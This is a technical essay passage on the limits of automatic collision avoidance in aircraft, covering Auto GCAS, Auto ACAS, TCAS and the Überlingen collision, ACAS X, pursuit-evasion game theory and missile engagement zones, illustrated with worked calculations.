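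Navigation errors make the software read the terrain height at the wrong point on the map. A horizontal error of 50 meters makes no difference over flat ground, but on a 30-degree slope it changes the height by 29 meters. This is dangerous if the software places the aircraft too far downhill, because the ground is then higher than the software calculates. The buffers and the standby mode cover ordinary errors, although an enemy who jams the navigation signals can choose when and where errors occur.

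At low speed, the maneuver fails even if the map is perfect. Suppose an aircraft's wings can just support its weight at 65 m/s. Maximum lift grows with the square of the speed, so the aircraft needs about 145 m/s to pull 5 g. At 92 m/s it can pull only 2 g, and at 68 m/s only about 1.1 g. The height formula for the pull-up has n − 1 in the denominator, where n is the load factor in g, so the height lost grows without limit as n approaches 1. From a 45-degree dive, the pull-up takes about 220 meters at 92 m/s but about 665 meters at 68 m/s, which is more than the 450 meters needed for a 5 g pull at 250 m/s.

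The formula assumes constant speed, but a real aircraft would speed up in the dive and regain lift. If there is enough height, a pilot can use this by lowering the nose first and pulling up later. Some slow aircraft outside the safe set of the standard recovery could therefore survive with a different one, while others are too low for any maneuver to help. Auto GCAS stays inactive in both cases and indicates to the pilot that the aircraft is too slow.

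Hook and colleagues propose using several recovery controllers, each for a different range of aircraft speeds and attitudes. They point out that earlier RTA research relied on one recovery region, which restricted the primary controller so much that using it for its better performance was hard to justify. The F-16 avoids most of this restriction because it usually flies fast enough for the pull-up to work.

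As the explanation predicts, the guarantee fails when a missing tower makes C wrong or when low speed keeps the recovery from reaching B in time. Engineers can deal with many of these failures because they can measure them in advance or detect the conditions in which they occur.

### Testing and pilot trust as another explanation

Auto GCAS may instead have succeeded because its developers tested it at length and took great care to win over pilots. Hobbs and Li describe it as the result of more than three decades of research and credit design choices such as the simple maneuver and the rarity of unnecessary interventions. On this view, similar testing and care might work against many other hazards, and the special properties of terrain would matter less.

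Good evidence supports this explanation. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base reports that the test program covered more than 141 flight hours and 1,600 automatic recoveries, about one recovery every five minutes. According to Hobbs and colleagues, test pilots trusted the system more because they knew it was 98 percent reliable.

Terrain alone can't explain the success, since the F-16's earlier warning systems failed over the same hills. Researchers also tested a version of automatic ground collision avoidance for small private aircraft. They found that it gave strong protection but activated unnecessarily on more than 30 percent of flights, with the problem worst around airports. That version still needed more tuning, even though the ground was just as static.

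But skill, training and testing weren't enough by themselves either. Griffin and colleagues report that neither total nor recent flying experience affected a pilot's rate of CFIT accidents, and that additional training did not prevent them. The radar-altimeter version of the 1980s had no map, and testing could not have made up for that.

The two explanations are also connected, because the properties of terrain make the tests informative. Even if all 1,600 test recoveries had succeeded, and were independent and typical of real emergencies, a failure rate of up to about 1 in 530 would still be consistent with the results at the 95 percent confidence level. To claim a lower rate, engineers have to argue from the tested dives to the untested ones. They can do this because the same physics applies to both, and the location of the ground doesn't depend on which dives they left untested. The same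 1,600 successes would support a much weaker conclusion about an opponent who deliberately sought out untested situations.

Pilots also trust the system partly because the hazard it avoids is terrain. They will trust a simple, familiar maneuver only if it works nearly every time, and they can accept being overridden more easily when nobody disputes the goal. The developers' care explains why pilots leave the system on, but not why a six-second simulation is accurate enough to act on.

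The most useful way to separate the explanations is to change the hazard while keeping the engineers, pilots and aircraft the same. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS), which is meant to prevent collisions between aircraft, comes close to that comparison. In 2012, two years after the team had finished testing the digital Auto GCAS, Griffin and colleagues wrote that Auto ACAS was still in design and that engineers had already redesigned it for air combat training. The delay by itself is weak evidence, since the program had chosen to work on ground collisions first. The changes engineers had to make once the obstacle could move are more revealing.

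## Mid-air collision: a hazard that moves without hostility

Mid-air collisions account for about 24 percent of F-16 losses, second only to crashes into the ground, according to Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. Most of them happen in training, as Turner, Lehmann and colleagues (2012) point out in *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft*, their description of Auto ACAS. Unlike the ground, the other aircraft moves, sometimes violently, but it isn't hostile. The two pilots may be trying to outmaneuver each other in a practice dogfight, but neither wants to collide.

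Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman who must stay at least 30 meters from the lead aircraft. If both fly at the same altitude, the state consists of eight numbers, two for each aircraft's position and two for its velocity. The wingman's controls affect only its own four. A wingman 31 meters away and closing fast may be inside the constraint set but outside the safe set, like the car near the wall. The leader, unlike the wall, can turn toward the wingman or away.

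A backup set is also harder to find. A fighter can avoid all terrain by climbing above it, but another fighter can follow it to any altitude. Two aircraft that have just separated stay safe only if neither turns back.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) describes an RTA system that accounts for a moving hazard. It measures safety with a function of time as well as of the aircraft's state, so it needs the other aircraft's motion as an input. The method worked in simulation, but its formal guarantee assumes that the protected aircraft can turn and accelerate as hard as the calculation requires. Real aircraft have limits, and a moving hazard can push them to those limits in ways that stationary terrain can't.

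### How the aircraft agree on an escape

Auto ACAS gets much of the missing information by having the aircraft exchange their planned escape maneuvers. Its designers kept the priorities of Auto GCAS, in which preventing collisions comes last.

Each aircraft first collects data on the others from a data link and, where available, its own radar. The software discards messages that are too old and uses the rest to estimate where the other aircraft are now. It then ranks them by distance and closing speed and keeps the three most dangerous.

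Next, the software predicts where its own aircraft would go over the following 4.5 seconds if it started an escape now. It has nine maneuvers to choose from. Seven combine a roll with a 5 g pull, and differ in how far the aircraft rolls from its present bank angle: not at all, or 30, 60 or 90 degrees to either side. The eighth is a "bunt", a nose-down push at −0.5 g. In the ninth, the aircraft continues what the pilot was doing, which can be best if the other aircraft is already moving out of the way.

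Simulating all nine maneuvers for every possible encounter would take too long, so the software considers three at a time: the best found so far and two from a list that engineers narrowed in advance for each type of encounter. If two aircraft meet nearly head-on, for example, the software drops every maneuver that banks left, so that each aircraft passes with the other on its left.

Each aircraft broadcasts its three candidate paths. The data link can't carry every point, so each aircraft sends four positions per path plus the starting and final velocities, and the receiving computer draws a smooth curve through the positions. Every computer then scores the combinations of paths by how far apart they would keep the aircraft. With three paths each, four aircraft have 3⁴, or 81, combinations.

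No central computer chooses the maneuvers, so each aircraft scores the combinations independently, and all of them must arrive at the same answer. Messages take time and sometimes get lost, so two computers could keep changing their plans in response to outdated information, like two people in a corridor who repeatedly step to the same side. Turner and colleagues prevent this by letting the software choose a new combination only at intervals. In between, it updates the predicted paths but keeps the same maneuvers.

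### When the escape begins

The software surrounds each aircraft's best escape path with a cone that widens as the prediction becomes less certain. When two cones touch at the same place and time, it requests the escape. If the cones already overlap, it does nothing, because the aircraft may have selected a bad combination of escape paths and a hard maneuver could cause a collision. This follows the rule of doing no harm, but it means the software gives no help in some real emergencies.

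Training rules usually keep the aircraft at least 500 feet (152 meters) apart. To avoid interrupting legal maneuvers, Auto ACAS has to start so late that the aircraft miss each other by less than that. In a simplified calculation that ignores gravity and the time needed to roll, an aircraft accelerating sideways at 5 g moves about 24.5t² meters off its original path in t seconds. On an exact collision course, one aircraft acting alone would need 2.5 seconds to create a gap of 152 meters, and two pulling in opposite directions would need 1.8 seconds, so Auto ACAS has to start with less time than that remaining.

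Cooperation therefore lets the system wait longer before it interrupts the pilots. But if both aircraft pulled in the same direction, they would create no gap, however hard they pulled. An F-16 pulling away from a hillside doesn't have this problem.

The escape ends once the aircraft are moving apart, or after 4.5 seconds at most. The system also stays inactive in close formation, where pilots fly near each other on purpose and closeness alone doesn't indicate an accident. The same is true of closeness to the ground for Auto GCAS during landing.

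### An aircraft that doesn't share its plans

Auto ACAS can also respond to an aircraft that sends no escape paths, as long as radar or another data link supplies its position and velocity. The software must then estimate the path. If the data include only the velocity, it usually extends the present course in a straight line. If they also show that the aircraft is turning hard, it continues the turn as a circle. It treats an aircraft moving very slowly as out of control and predicts that it will fall like a thrown object.

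These guesses quickly become unreliable. If the other pilot starts a 5 g turn just after the prediction, the aircraft will be about 98 meters from the predicted position after 2 seconds and almost 500 meters after 4.5. A buffer of 500 meters would make the system useless for dogfight training, because pilots routinely fly much closer than that. Turner and colleagues widen the uncertainty to allow for the other pilot's unknown intentions, but widening it enough to cover every possible turn would cause constant interruptions.

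The protected aircraft also has to create the whole gap itself. A fighter's radar covers mainly the area ahead, so it may miss an aircraft approaching from behind, a blind spot that a data link doesn't have.

### Good test flights, but no suitable data link

The United States and Sweden tested an early version over 32 flights. According to FlightGlobal's *"Very different" version of civil system provides last-minute automatic avoidance*, the team counted 343 "successful" simulated collision runs out of 586 attempts. A run can also fail because the crews miss the planned positions, so the system's own success rate may have been higher than 59 percent. Turner and colleagues report that the system consistently prevented collisions in these tests, which ended in 2003. They also report that the data link sometimes failed, pilots disliked some of the maneuvers, and the software couldn't handle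 very rapid changes in the encounter.

Ten years later, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School tried the redesigned software. *TPS students ready Auto ACAS for initial testing* (Mowry, 2013) reports five missions with 29 automatic maneuvers. One F-16 held its course while the other performed the escapes, and the two flew at different altitudes with a 500-foot safety bubble to protect the crews. The missions were a good test of whether the software could trigger and fly an escape, but a weaker test of coordination because only one aircraft moved out of the way. The pilots disagreed about whether some maneuvers matched what an average pilot would have done.

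In later flight tests, described in an Aviation Week article reposted on a Norwegian blog as *acas for jagerfly veldig informativt* (2017), two F-16s approached each other with a small real difference in altitude that the software did not take into account. When Auto ACAS activated, one aircraft pushed down while the other pulled up. A test pilot explained that tiny differences in altitude had determined which aircraft went which way. Which one climbs hardly matters for avoiding a collision, as long as both computers select the same one to climb.

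Near the ground, avoiding another aircraft can conflict with avoiding the terrain, so engineers combined the two systems into the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS). Ed Griffin, who managed the program at Lockheed Martin, explained the principle in another reposted Aviation Week article, *aw vil fly noen gang kunne fly seg selv* (2016). Ground avoidance has priority, and the air system checks the terrain so that it never chooses an escape that would then require a ground recovery. If one of two low-flying aircraft has no room to descend, the software has to find a combination of maneuvers in which that aircraft doesn't descend. Unlike terrain, the other aircraft can adjust its path to make this possible.

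AFRL completed successful flight tests of the integrated system in 2017, but the Air Force did not field it. Amy Burns told Wetsig that the system lacked a fast, encrypted data link suitable for operations. The link used in the tests could not go into regular service, for technical and logistical reasons. Money and priorities probably mattered as well. Griffin said at one point that there was "no official requirement" for the system, according to Aviation Week's *Next Steps For Auto-Integrated Collision Avoidance On F-16*.

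Aircraft must exchange updates frequently because they have little time to avoid a collision. Two fighters flying head-on at 250 m/s each close at 500 m/s, so with one message a second they would be 500 meters closer by the next update. Kevin Price of AFRL wants at least 20 updates a second and ideally 40, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. and UK Are Developing Collision Avoidance Tech for the F-35* (2025). At those rates, the fighters would close 25 or 12.5 meters between updates. Auto GCAS doesn't need these updates because each aircraft carries its own map.

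As of July 2025, the United States and Britain were testing a related system on F-35s at Edwards Air Force Base. It is meant to prevent collisions with civilian aircraft, which share no suitable data link with the F-35. Its name, Collision Avoidance Manual Deconfliction, suggests that the pilot would fly the escape maneuver. The F-35 program had postponed the system beyond the current Block 4 upgrade and, Price said, had nearly removed it.

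The comparison partly supports both explanations for the success of Auto GCAS. Much the same team, using the same careful approach, built a system that worked against a moving aircraft in tests. But the system depends on equipment in the other aircraft, which one side's skill and testing can't provide.

### TCAS and the collision over Überlingen

Airliners have relied on coordinated escapes for decades. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. TCAS works out the distance from how long each reply takes to arrive. It first warns the pilots of nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach.

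If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate to select opposite directions. If one selects "climb" first, it sends a message that restricts the other to "descend". If both select the same direction at once, a fixed rule based on the aircraft's identification codes determines which one changes. Pplware's *Dois aviões quase colidiram sobre o Atlântico* reports that in July 2026 an Airbus and a Boeing flew toward each other over the Atlantic at the same altitude. TCAS instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, and the aircraft passed safely.

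TCAS leaves the maneuver to the pilots, so its coordinated instructions are useful only if both crews follow them. On July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with a crew of two were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

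The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instruction to descend. On the Tupolev, one pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but another replied that the controller was sending them down. The controller, who did not know about the TCAS instructions, repeated his instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided at about 34,900 feet, 36 seconds after the first resolution advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

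The TCAS instructions would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed them. A normal TCAS climb or descent is 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Even if both crews had taken five seconds to react, each aircraft would have moved about 775 feet in the remaining 31 seconds, leaving them about 1,550 feet apart.

The two crews followed different sources of instructions, and each had reason to trust its own. Pilots normally obey controllers, as the Tupolev's crew did, and German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. A similar conflict had nearly caused a larger disaster in Japan the year before, when two airliners carrying 677 people missed each other by a few meters, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*. The crew of one had initially followed the controller instead of TCAS.

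International rules now make clear that a resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction. Engineers also changed TCAS so that it better detects when an aircraft is moving against its advisory and can reverse the instructions to both aircraft. These remedies work because pilots can all learn the same rule and crews aren't looking for new ways to defeat it.

Auto ACAS avoids the problem differently, by flying the escape maneuver itself. In the last two seconds, there is no time for a controller to give a conflicting instruction or for the pilots to discuss one.

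### ACAS X and the average pilot

Like TCAS, its intended successor ACAS X advises pilots and coordinates opposite maneuvers. TCAS applies fixed rules written by engineers, while ACAS X chooses its advice with a Markov decision process, a model in which the present state and the chosen action determine how likely each next state is.

For a vertical encounter, the state includes the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are horizontally close, and the current advisory. Engineers assign a very high cost to a collision and much lower costs to alerts and changes of advice. The expected total cost of giving advice a in state s is then

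$$Q(s,a)=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The first term, c, is the immediate cost. P is the probability that the encounter moves to state s′ in the next step, and the last term is the expected cost from there if the system keeps giving the best advice. Engineers calculate these costs in advance, working backward from the closest approach, and store them in a table. In flight, the computer looks up the advice with the lowest cost, allowing for measurement errors.

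The other pilot appears only in P. In the basic version of the model, the other aircraft's vertical acceleration varies at random from second to second. Small changes are more likely than large ones, and upward changes are as likely as downward ones. The model also includes a random delay before the system's own pilot responds. Random acceleration is a reasonable assumption for a pilot flying normally, who has no reason to keep moving toward the protected aircraft. It also lets ACAS X prepare for a range of movements. This may be why Wes Olson of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, according to FlightGlobal, told a US safety hearing that the system could handle unexpected maneuvers better.

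The assumption matters when a pilot keeps accelerating in one direction. Suppose the random acceleration has a typical size (standard deviation) of 1 m/s² and takes a new, independent value each second. Over 20 seconds, the ups and downs largely cancel out, and the aircraft typically ends up about 52 meters above or below its expected altitude. A pilot who accelerated upward at a steady 1 m/s² would end up 200 meters above it. Under the model, the probability of ending up that far above it is about 1 in 19,000, although the acceleration in each second is ordinary.

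ACAS X would measure the growing vertical speed and could change its advice. But each new calculation would still assume that the next acceleration is as likely to be down as up. The formula chooses the advice that works best on average across the other pilot's possible movements, and a pursuer's movements wouldn't follow the assumed probabilities.

### The cost of being visible

All these systems need the other aircraft's position, which military aircraft sometimes have reasons to conceal. On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reports that the helicopter was on a training flight but was not broadcasting its position through the usual system, ADS-B Out, because of security concerns.

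Broadcasting would not have triggered an instruction to climb or descend. At the safety hearing, a Federal Aviation Administration official said that TCAS and the airliner version of ACAS X withhold those instructions at such low altitude and would have given only a traffic warning. A prototype of the helicopter version of ACAS X would have warned the Black Hawk's crew 73 seconds before the collision.

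Congress has since argued about which aircraft must carry equipment to receive other aircraft's positions. The Pentagon withdrew its support for a Senate bill, citing costs and "operational security risks". The House passed its own bill in 2026, which requires collision-prevention technology on military aircraft by 2031 but exempts fighters, bombers and drones, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. On November 17, 2026, two leading senators announced an agreement covering civilian aircraft, but the military provisions were still unresolved.

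The Pentagon's concern is understandable because a signal that helps an airliner avoid a fighter could also help an enemy find the fighter. Encryption can hide a message's contents from an enemy, but it also hides them from any friendly aircraft without the key.

### What cooperation replaces

When the hazard is another aircraft, the constraint set changes as that aircraft moves, so a stored map can't represent it, and no single maneuver is always right. Instead of relying on a map, the aircraft exchange their positions and planned escape maneuvers. Shared rules help them avoid escaping in the same direction. If an aircraft doesn't communicate, the system predicts its likely path using a model of ordinary flying.

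An enemy would not send truthful escape plans. A shared rule could even help an enemy who knew it, because an aircraft that always banks right in a head-on encounter is easier to predict. An enemy also would not have to fly like an ordinary pilot, especially after learning which behavior the model assigns a low probability.

The radar-based version of Auto ACAS could sometimes prevent an accidental collision in a real dogfight, because most enemy pilots don't want to ram another aircraft. However, its designers did not require it to operate on combat missions, and it would protect only against collisions that both pilots want to avoid. It would not protect against a missile, whose guidance system corrects its course whenever the target turns away.

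## An opponent that reacts

Auto GCAS can rely on one simulated recovery because the ground will be in the same place whatever the aircraft does. An enemy pilot or a missile's guidance system can detect the start of the recovery and respond to it. A simulation that assumes one response does not cover the others, and an enemy has good reason to choose one of those.

Simulating all the responses quickly becomes impractical. Suppose an enemy aircraft can turn left, turn right or fly straight, and can choose again every half second. It can follow 3¹², or 531,441, different paths during a six-second recovery. A computer that runs the test 12 times a second would have to simulate more than six million paths every second, and a real pilot has far more than three choices.

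A guarantee therefore has to cover every move the opponent could make within assumed limits. Let b stand for the opponent's whole sequence of moves. The predicted state φ now depends on b as well as on the starting state x, and a recovery is safe only if

$$\phi(t;x,b)\in C\ \text{ for every } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } T,\quad\text{and}\quad \phi(T;x,b)\in B,\quad\text{for every allowed } b.$$

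Hobbs and colleagues treat wind the same way, but wind moves an aircraft only slightly off its predicted path in six seconds. In that time, an enemy aircraft that starts a 5 g turn can end up more than 800 meters from its expected position, which is too far for a buffer to cover.

### A hazard that accelerates toward the car

In the car example, replace the wall with a hazard that starts at rest and can accelerate toward the car at up to w m/s². The car still brakes at 1 m/s², and once it has stopped it can keep accelerating backward at the same rate. In the worst case, the hazard accelerates as hard as it can from the moment the car brakes. Each second, the closing speed v then falls by only 1 − w meters per second instead of 1, and the car avoids a collision only if

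$$v^2\le 2(1-w)d.$$

For a car approaching at 10 m/s, this gives the following distances:

| Hazard's acceleration w (m/s²) | Distance needed | Time until the gap stops shrinking | Car's speed in reverse by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a wall) | 50 m | 10 s | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 m | 20 s | 10 m/s |
| 0.9 | 500 m | 100 s | 90 m/s |
| 1 or more | No distance is enough | Never | – |

At w = 1 the hazard cancels the brakes, so the closing speed stays at 10 m/s and the car and the hazard collide however far apart they start. Just below 1, a small error in the assumed limit greatly changes the distance the car needs. If engineers assume 0.9 and the real figure is 0.95, the car needs 1,000 meters, twice what they allowed.

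The hazard also removes the car's backup set. A car stopped in front of a wall is safe forever, but a hazard that keeps accelerating toward a stopped car, however weakly, will eventually hit it. The car has to end up moving away fast enough, and that state remains safe only while the assumption about w holds.

### Pursuit as a game

One line of algebra is enough for the car because it can only move forward and backward. When both sides can turn, the pursuer's and evader's best moves depend on each other. Mathematicians model this as a differential game, in which two sides with opposed goals steer a moving system at the same time.

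Rufus Isaacs developed the theory in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute then working mainly for the US Air Force. According to MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, he and his colleagues were looking for the best way to steer a missile at an aircraft, but for each scheme they could find an evasive maneuver that would make the missile miss. Isaacs concluded that the problem had no answer unless they also looked for the aircraft's best escape. His first report, in 1951, included the problem of a car trying to run down a pedestrian in an empty parking lot. The car is faster, but the pedestrian can turn more sharply, so whether the car hits the pedestrian depends on their speeds and on the car's size and turning circle.

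Solving such a game shows the starting states from which the pursuer can force a capture whatever the evader does. All the other states make up the evader's largest possible safe set.

Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, describe a way to compute the unsafe states by working backward from the collision. Their method uses a differential equation, but a version with short time steps shows the idea. Let V₀(x) be the present distance between the two vehicles minus the distance that counts as a collision. Then let V with the subscript k be the smallest margin the evader can be sure of over the next k steps:

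$$V_{k+1}(x)=\min\Bigl\{V_0(x),\ \max_a\,\min_b\,V_k(x')\Bigr\}.$$

Here a is the evader's control, b is the pursuer's, and x′ is the state one step later. The evader picks the control that maximizes the future margin, and the pursuer then picks the one that minimizes it. A state is unsafe if its margin falls to zero or below. The outer minimum ensures that a collision still counts if the margin later recovers. Without it, the calculation could count the evader as safe after it passed straight through the pursuer.

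Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on a game with a known solution, in which two aircraft fly at the same altitude and at fixed speeds. They compared their results with about 240,000 points on the boundary of the true unsafe set, and the average error was less than 3 percent of the spacing between grid points. However, their program is designed for accuracy and can err in either direction. It may label a narrow strip of unsafe states as safe, so a monitor that used its results would still need a margin.

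They also applied the method to about 1,600 cases from air traffic over northern California and Nevada, treating each aircraft in turn as the pursuer of the other. The method caught every potential conflict and raised only three false alarms, which is encouraging because worst-case assumptions often produce constant alarms. But airliners at high altitude normally stay miles apart, so assuming the worst causes few false alarms there. Fighter pilots in a practice dogfight, by contrast, deliberately fly where a hostile pilot could ram them.

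### Who sees whose move

In the formula above, the evader chooses first and the pursuer responds. This order can decide whether a state is safe. Suppose the car is too close to stop and can only swerve left or right, while the hazard has time to block one side. The car can always escape if the hazard has to commit to a side first, but the hazard can always block it if the car has to commit first. If both commit without seeing the other's choice, the car can swerve at random and escape half the time, but it has no guarantee. In *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion*, Isaacs studied a marksman firing at a target that maneuvers to confuse his aim, and the solution there is also a probability, that of hitting the target.

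Mitchell and colleagues let the pursuer see the evader's present control but not its future ones. They chose this because erring slightly in the pursuer's favor makes the unsafe set too large rather than too small. In many games, this advantage disappears. The Intent Lab, a robotics group at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that the players need to know only the present state if each side's controls affect the motion separately, as when two drivers turn their own steering wheels.

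Knowing the other side's future controls is a much bigger advantage. Mitchell and colleagues reject the assumption that one side has this knowledge, because the systems they study keep reacting to the present state. But the assumption fits Auto GCAS quite well, because its one maneuver is public knowledge. An enemy who recognized the start of a recovery would know roughly where the aircraft would be for the next several seconds.

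*Dominance Regions of Pursuit-evasion Games in Non-anticipative Information Patterns* (2025) considers the points that an evader can reach by a course that works against every possible pursuit. In open space, these are all the points it can reach before the pursuer can. An evader with enough of a head start could therefore announce such a course in advance and still arrive. Secrecy and quick reactions matter most when the pursuer is close.

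### The cost of computing the safe set

To apply the method, a computer divides each state variable into steps and calculates a margin for every combination. With 100 steps per variable, three variables give a million combinations and five give 10 billion. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could study systems with up to three variables interactively, while four or five were slow but feasible. Because each additional variable multiplies the number of combinations by 100, a computer with 10,000 times the speed and memory can handle only two more variables.

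The two-aircraft game needs three variables because only the relative position and heading matter. The CMU Intent Lab's version has five, since both vehicles can also change speed. If the aircraft can climb and dive as well, the state needs at least eight: three for relative position, one for the difference in heading, two for the speeds and two for the climb angles. That makes 10¹⁶ combinations, and storing one four-byte number for each would take 40 million gigabytes. A second opponent adds six more variables.

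Engineers can do the calculation before the flight and store the results in a table, as they do for ACAS X, but the table still has to fit in the aircraft's computer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest splitting a large problem into several smaller ones. Any error this introduces makes the unsafe set larger, so the guarantee still holds, but the aircraft must avoid some states in which it could have flown safely.

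This is why much published work on avoiding missiles uses models simple enough to solve with a formula. These models leave out a great deal, but they include one weakness that every missile has.

### Missiles run out of fuel

The condition for the car assumed that the hazard could accelerate forever. No weapon can. Suppose the hazard has an acceleration of 2 m/s², twice what the car can manage, but only for five seconds, after which it coasts. The car again approaches at 10 m/s and brakes as soon as the hazard moves. During the five seconds, the closing speed rises to 15 m/s and the gap shrinks by 62.5 meters. The closing speed then falls by 1 m/s every second, and the gap shrinks by another 112.5 meters before it starts to grow. A distance of 175 meters is therefore enough, although no distance would be enough against the same hazard with unlimited fuel. For a burn of τ seconds and any w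 of at least 1, the distance needed is

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2}+wv\tau+\frac{w(w-1)\tau^2}{2}.$$

Accelerating later, while the car is already braking, gives the hazard no advantage because it has less time to use the extra speed.

A fighter facing a missile is in a similar position. *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (2025) assumes that the missile is considerably faster than the aircraft and can turn considerably harder. If a missile can pull 30 g at full speed and the aircraft 9 g, the aircraft can't evade it by turning alone while the missile is fast. But once the motor burns out, drag slows the missile, and its maximum lift falls with the square of its speed. At half its original speed, it can pull only 7.5 g. So the aircraft may survive if it can stay out of reach until the missile has slowed enough.

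Von Moll and Weintraub (2023), in *Basic Engagement Zones*, work out how far away that is. The two AFRL engineers define an engagement zone as the states in which a threat could hit the aircraft if the aircraft kept to its present course. In their model, the missile flies at constant speed, can turn instantly and has a total range R. The aircraft flies at a fraction μ of the missile's speed, so it covers a distance of μR before the missile is spent. It is safe if it is by then more than R + r from the launch point, where r is the distance at which the missile can destroy it. If ξ is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the direction of the launcher, the zone extends to a distance of

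$$\rho=\mu R\left[\cos\xi+\sqrt{\cos^2\xi-1+\frac{(R+r)^2}{\mu^2R^2}}\right].$$

This simplifies to (1 + μ)R + r for an aircraft flying straight at the launcher and (1 − μ)R + r for one flying directly away. For example, suppose a hypothetical missile has a range of 40 kilometers and the aircraft flies at 250 m/s, or 30 percent of the missile's speed. Ignoring r, the missile can reach the aircraft from 52 kilometers if the aircraft is approaching, 38 if it is crossing and 28 if it is leaving.

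An aircraft outside the zone is safe however the missile steers. The missile's fastest way to intercept an aircraft on a steady course is to fly straight to the meeting point, so if it can't get there in time, no other path will work. The model is conservative, because a real missile can't turn instantly. "Hold this course" can then serve as a backup controller, with the states outside the zone as its safe set. This is the same kind of guarantee that Auto GCAS has against the ground, and it holds even though the opponent reacts.

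The aircraft can fly closer if its backup controller turns it around to escape. At 250 m/s, a 180-degree turn at 5 g takes about 16 seconds. The missile flies for 48 seconds, which leaves the aircraft 32 seconds to fly away, covering about 8 kilometers. An approaching aircraft that starts to turn at the moment of launch is therefore safe if the missile is launched from at least about 32 kilometers away, compared with 52 kilometers if the aircraft flies on. Each second of delay adds half a kilometer to this distance, because the aircraft flies a quarter of a kilometer closer and has one second less to escape. A 10-second delay raises it to 37 kilometers.

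Military planners make a similar distinction. *PoKER* (2026), a model for estimating an air-to-air missile's chance of destroying its target, separates the missile's maximum range against a passive target from the range within which it can hit even a target that evades as hard as it can. Between these two ranges, the outcome depends on what the target does and how soon it starts.

An aircraft can also shorten the chase by having its own missile intercept the attacking one. *Escape Regions of the Active Target Defense Differential Game* (2015) works out where an aircraft must start to be certain of escaping this way. In the simplest case, the two missiles are equally fast and start 20 kilometers apart, and the aircraft starts on the line between them and flies at half their speed. The aircraft escapes if it can reach the midpoint before the attacking missile does, so it can start up to 5 kilometers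 on the attacking missile's side. Escape is guaranteed only if the aircraft and its defending missile both play their best strategies.

### When the assumed limit is wrong

These guarantees depend on accurate figures for the weapon. If the hazard in the car example burned for eight seconds instead of five, the car would need 274 meters. A car that began braking at 175 meters would crash at about 14 m/s, faster than its approach speed of 10 m/s, even though the monitor had worked as designed.

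Something like this may have happened in the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Reuters interviewed two Indian and three Pakistani officials about the loss of an Indian Rafale, a French-made fighter. According to its report, carried by RNZ (2025), faulty intelligence had led Rafale pilots to believe they were outside the range of Pakistan's Chinese-made PL-15 missiles, which they thought was only about 150 kilometers. Pakistani officials say the missile came from about 200 kilometers away, The Aviationist (2025) reports. Both figures come from officials on the two sides, so they deserve some caution. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London, wrote more guardedly that the missile "may have contributed" to India's losses, according to The Wire. It gave the manufacturer's official range for the export version as at least 145 kilometers,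 but listed the range as 190 kilometers in its own chart.

Engineers could protect against such errors by assuming a longer range, but planning for 200 kilometers instead of 150 closes off 78 percent more area around each launcher. There is also no obvious limit to the range they should assume. Surveyors can measure and publish a mountain's height, but a country has good reasons to conceal or understate the range of its missiles, and to improve them after its enemies have measured them.

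*Inferring Turn-Rate-Limited Engagement Zones with Sacrificial Agents for Safe Trajectory Planning* (Stagg and Peterson, 2026) proposes measuring an unknown weapon by sending cheap drones toward it. Each drone flies in a straight line and reports its path and whether the weapon hit it. A computer then searches for every combination of launcher position, heading, turning radius and range that fits these results, and plans a route that keeps a valuable aircraft outside the engagement zones of all of them. In simulations, five to twelve drones were enough to recover the weapon's characteristics accurately. Estimating the missile's speed also requires knowing when each missile was launched.

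The route is rightly conservative because it allows for every weapon the computer found to fit the evidence. But the method assumes that the launcher stays put and hits every drone it can reach. That assumption is reasonable for an automatic defense, and much less so for a commander who suspects what the drones are for.

Other researchers accept that they won't know the weapon exactly, so they calculate a probability. *Probabilistic Weapon Engagement Zones for a Turn Constrained Pursuer* (2025) estimates the chance that an aircraft is inside the true zone when the missile's characteristics are uncertain, and *Interception-Driven Inverse Reachability for Engagement Zone Construction* (2026) does the same for an uncertain launch position. A planner can then choose a route that keeps the risk below, say, 1 percent. This is useful but much weaker than a guarantee. A pilot who flew 100 missions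 with an independent 1 percent chance of being hit on each would have a 63 percent chance of being hit at least once. The 1 percent figure is also only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it, and the opponent can change those by buying a different missile.

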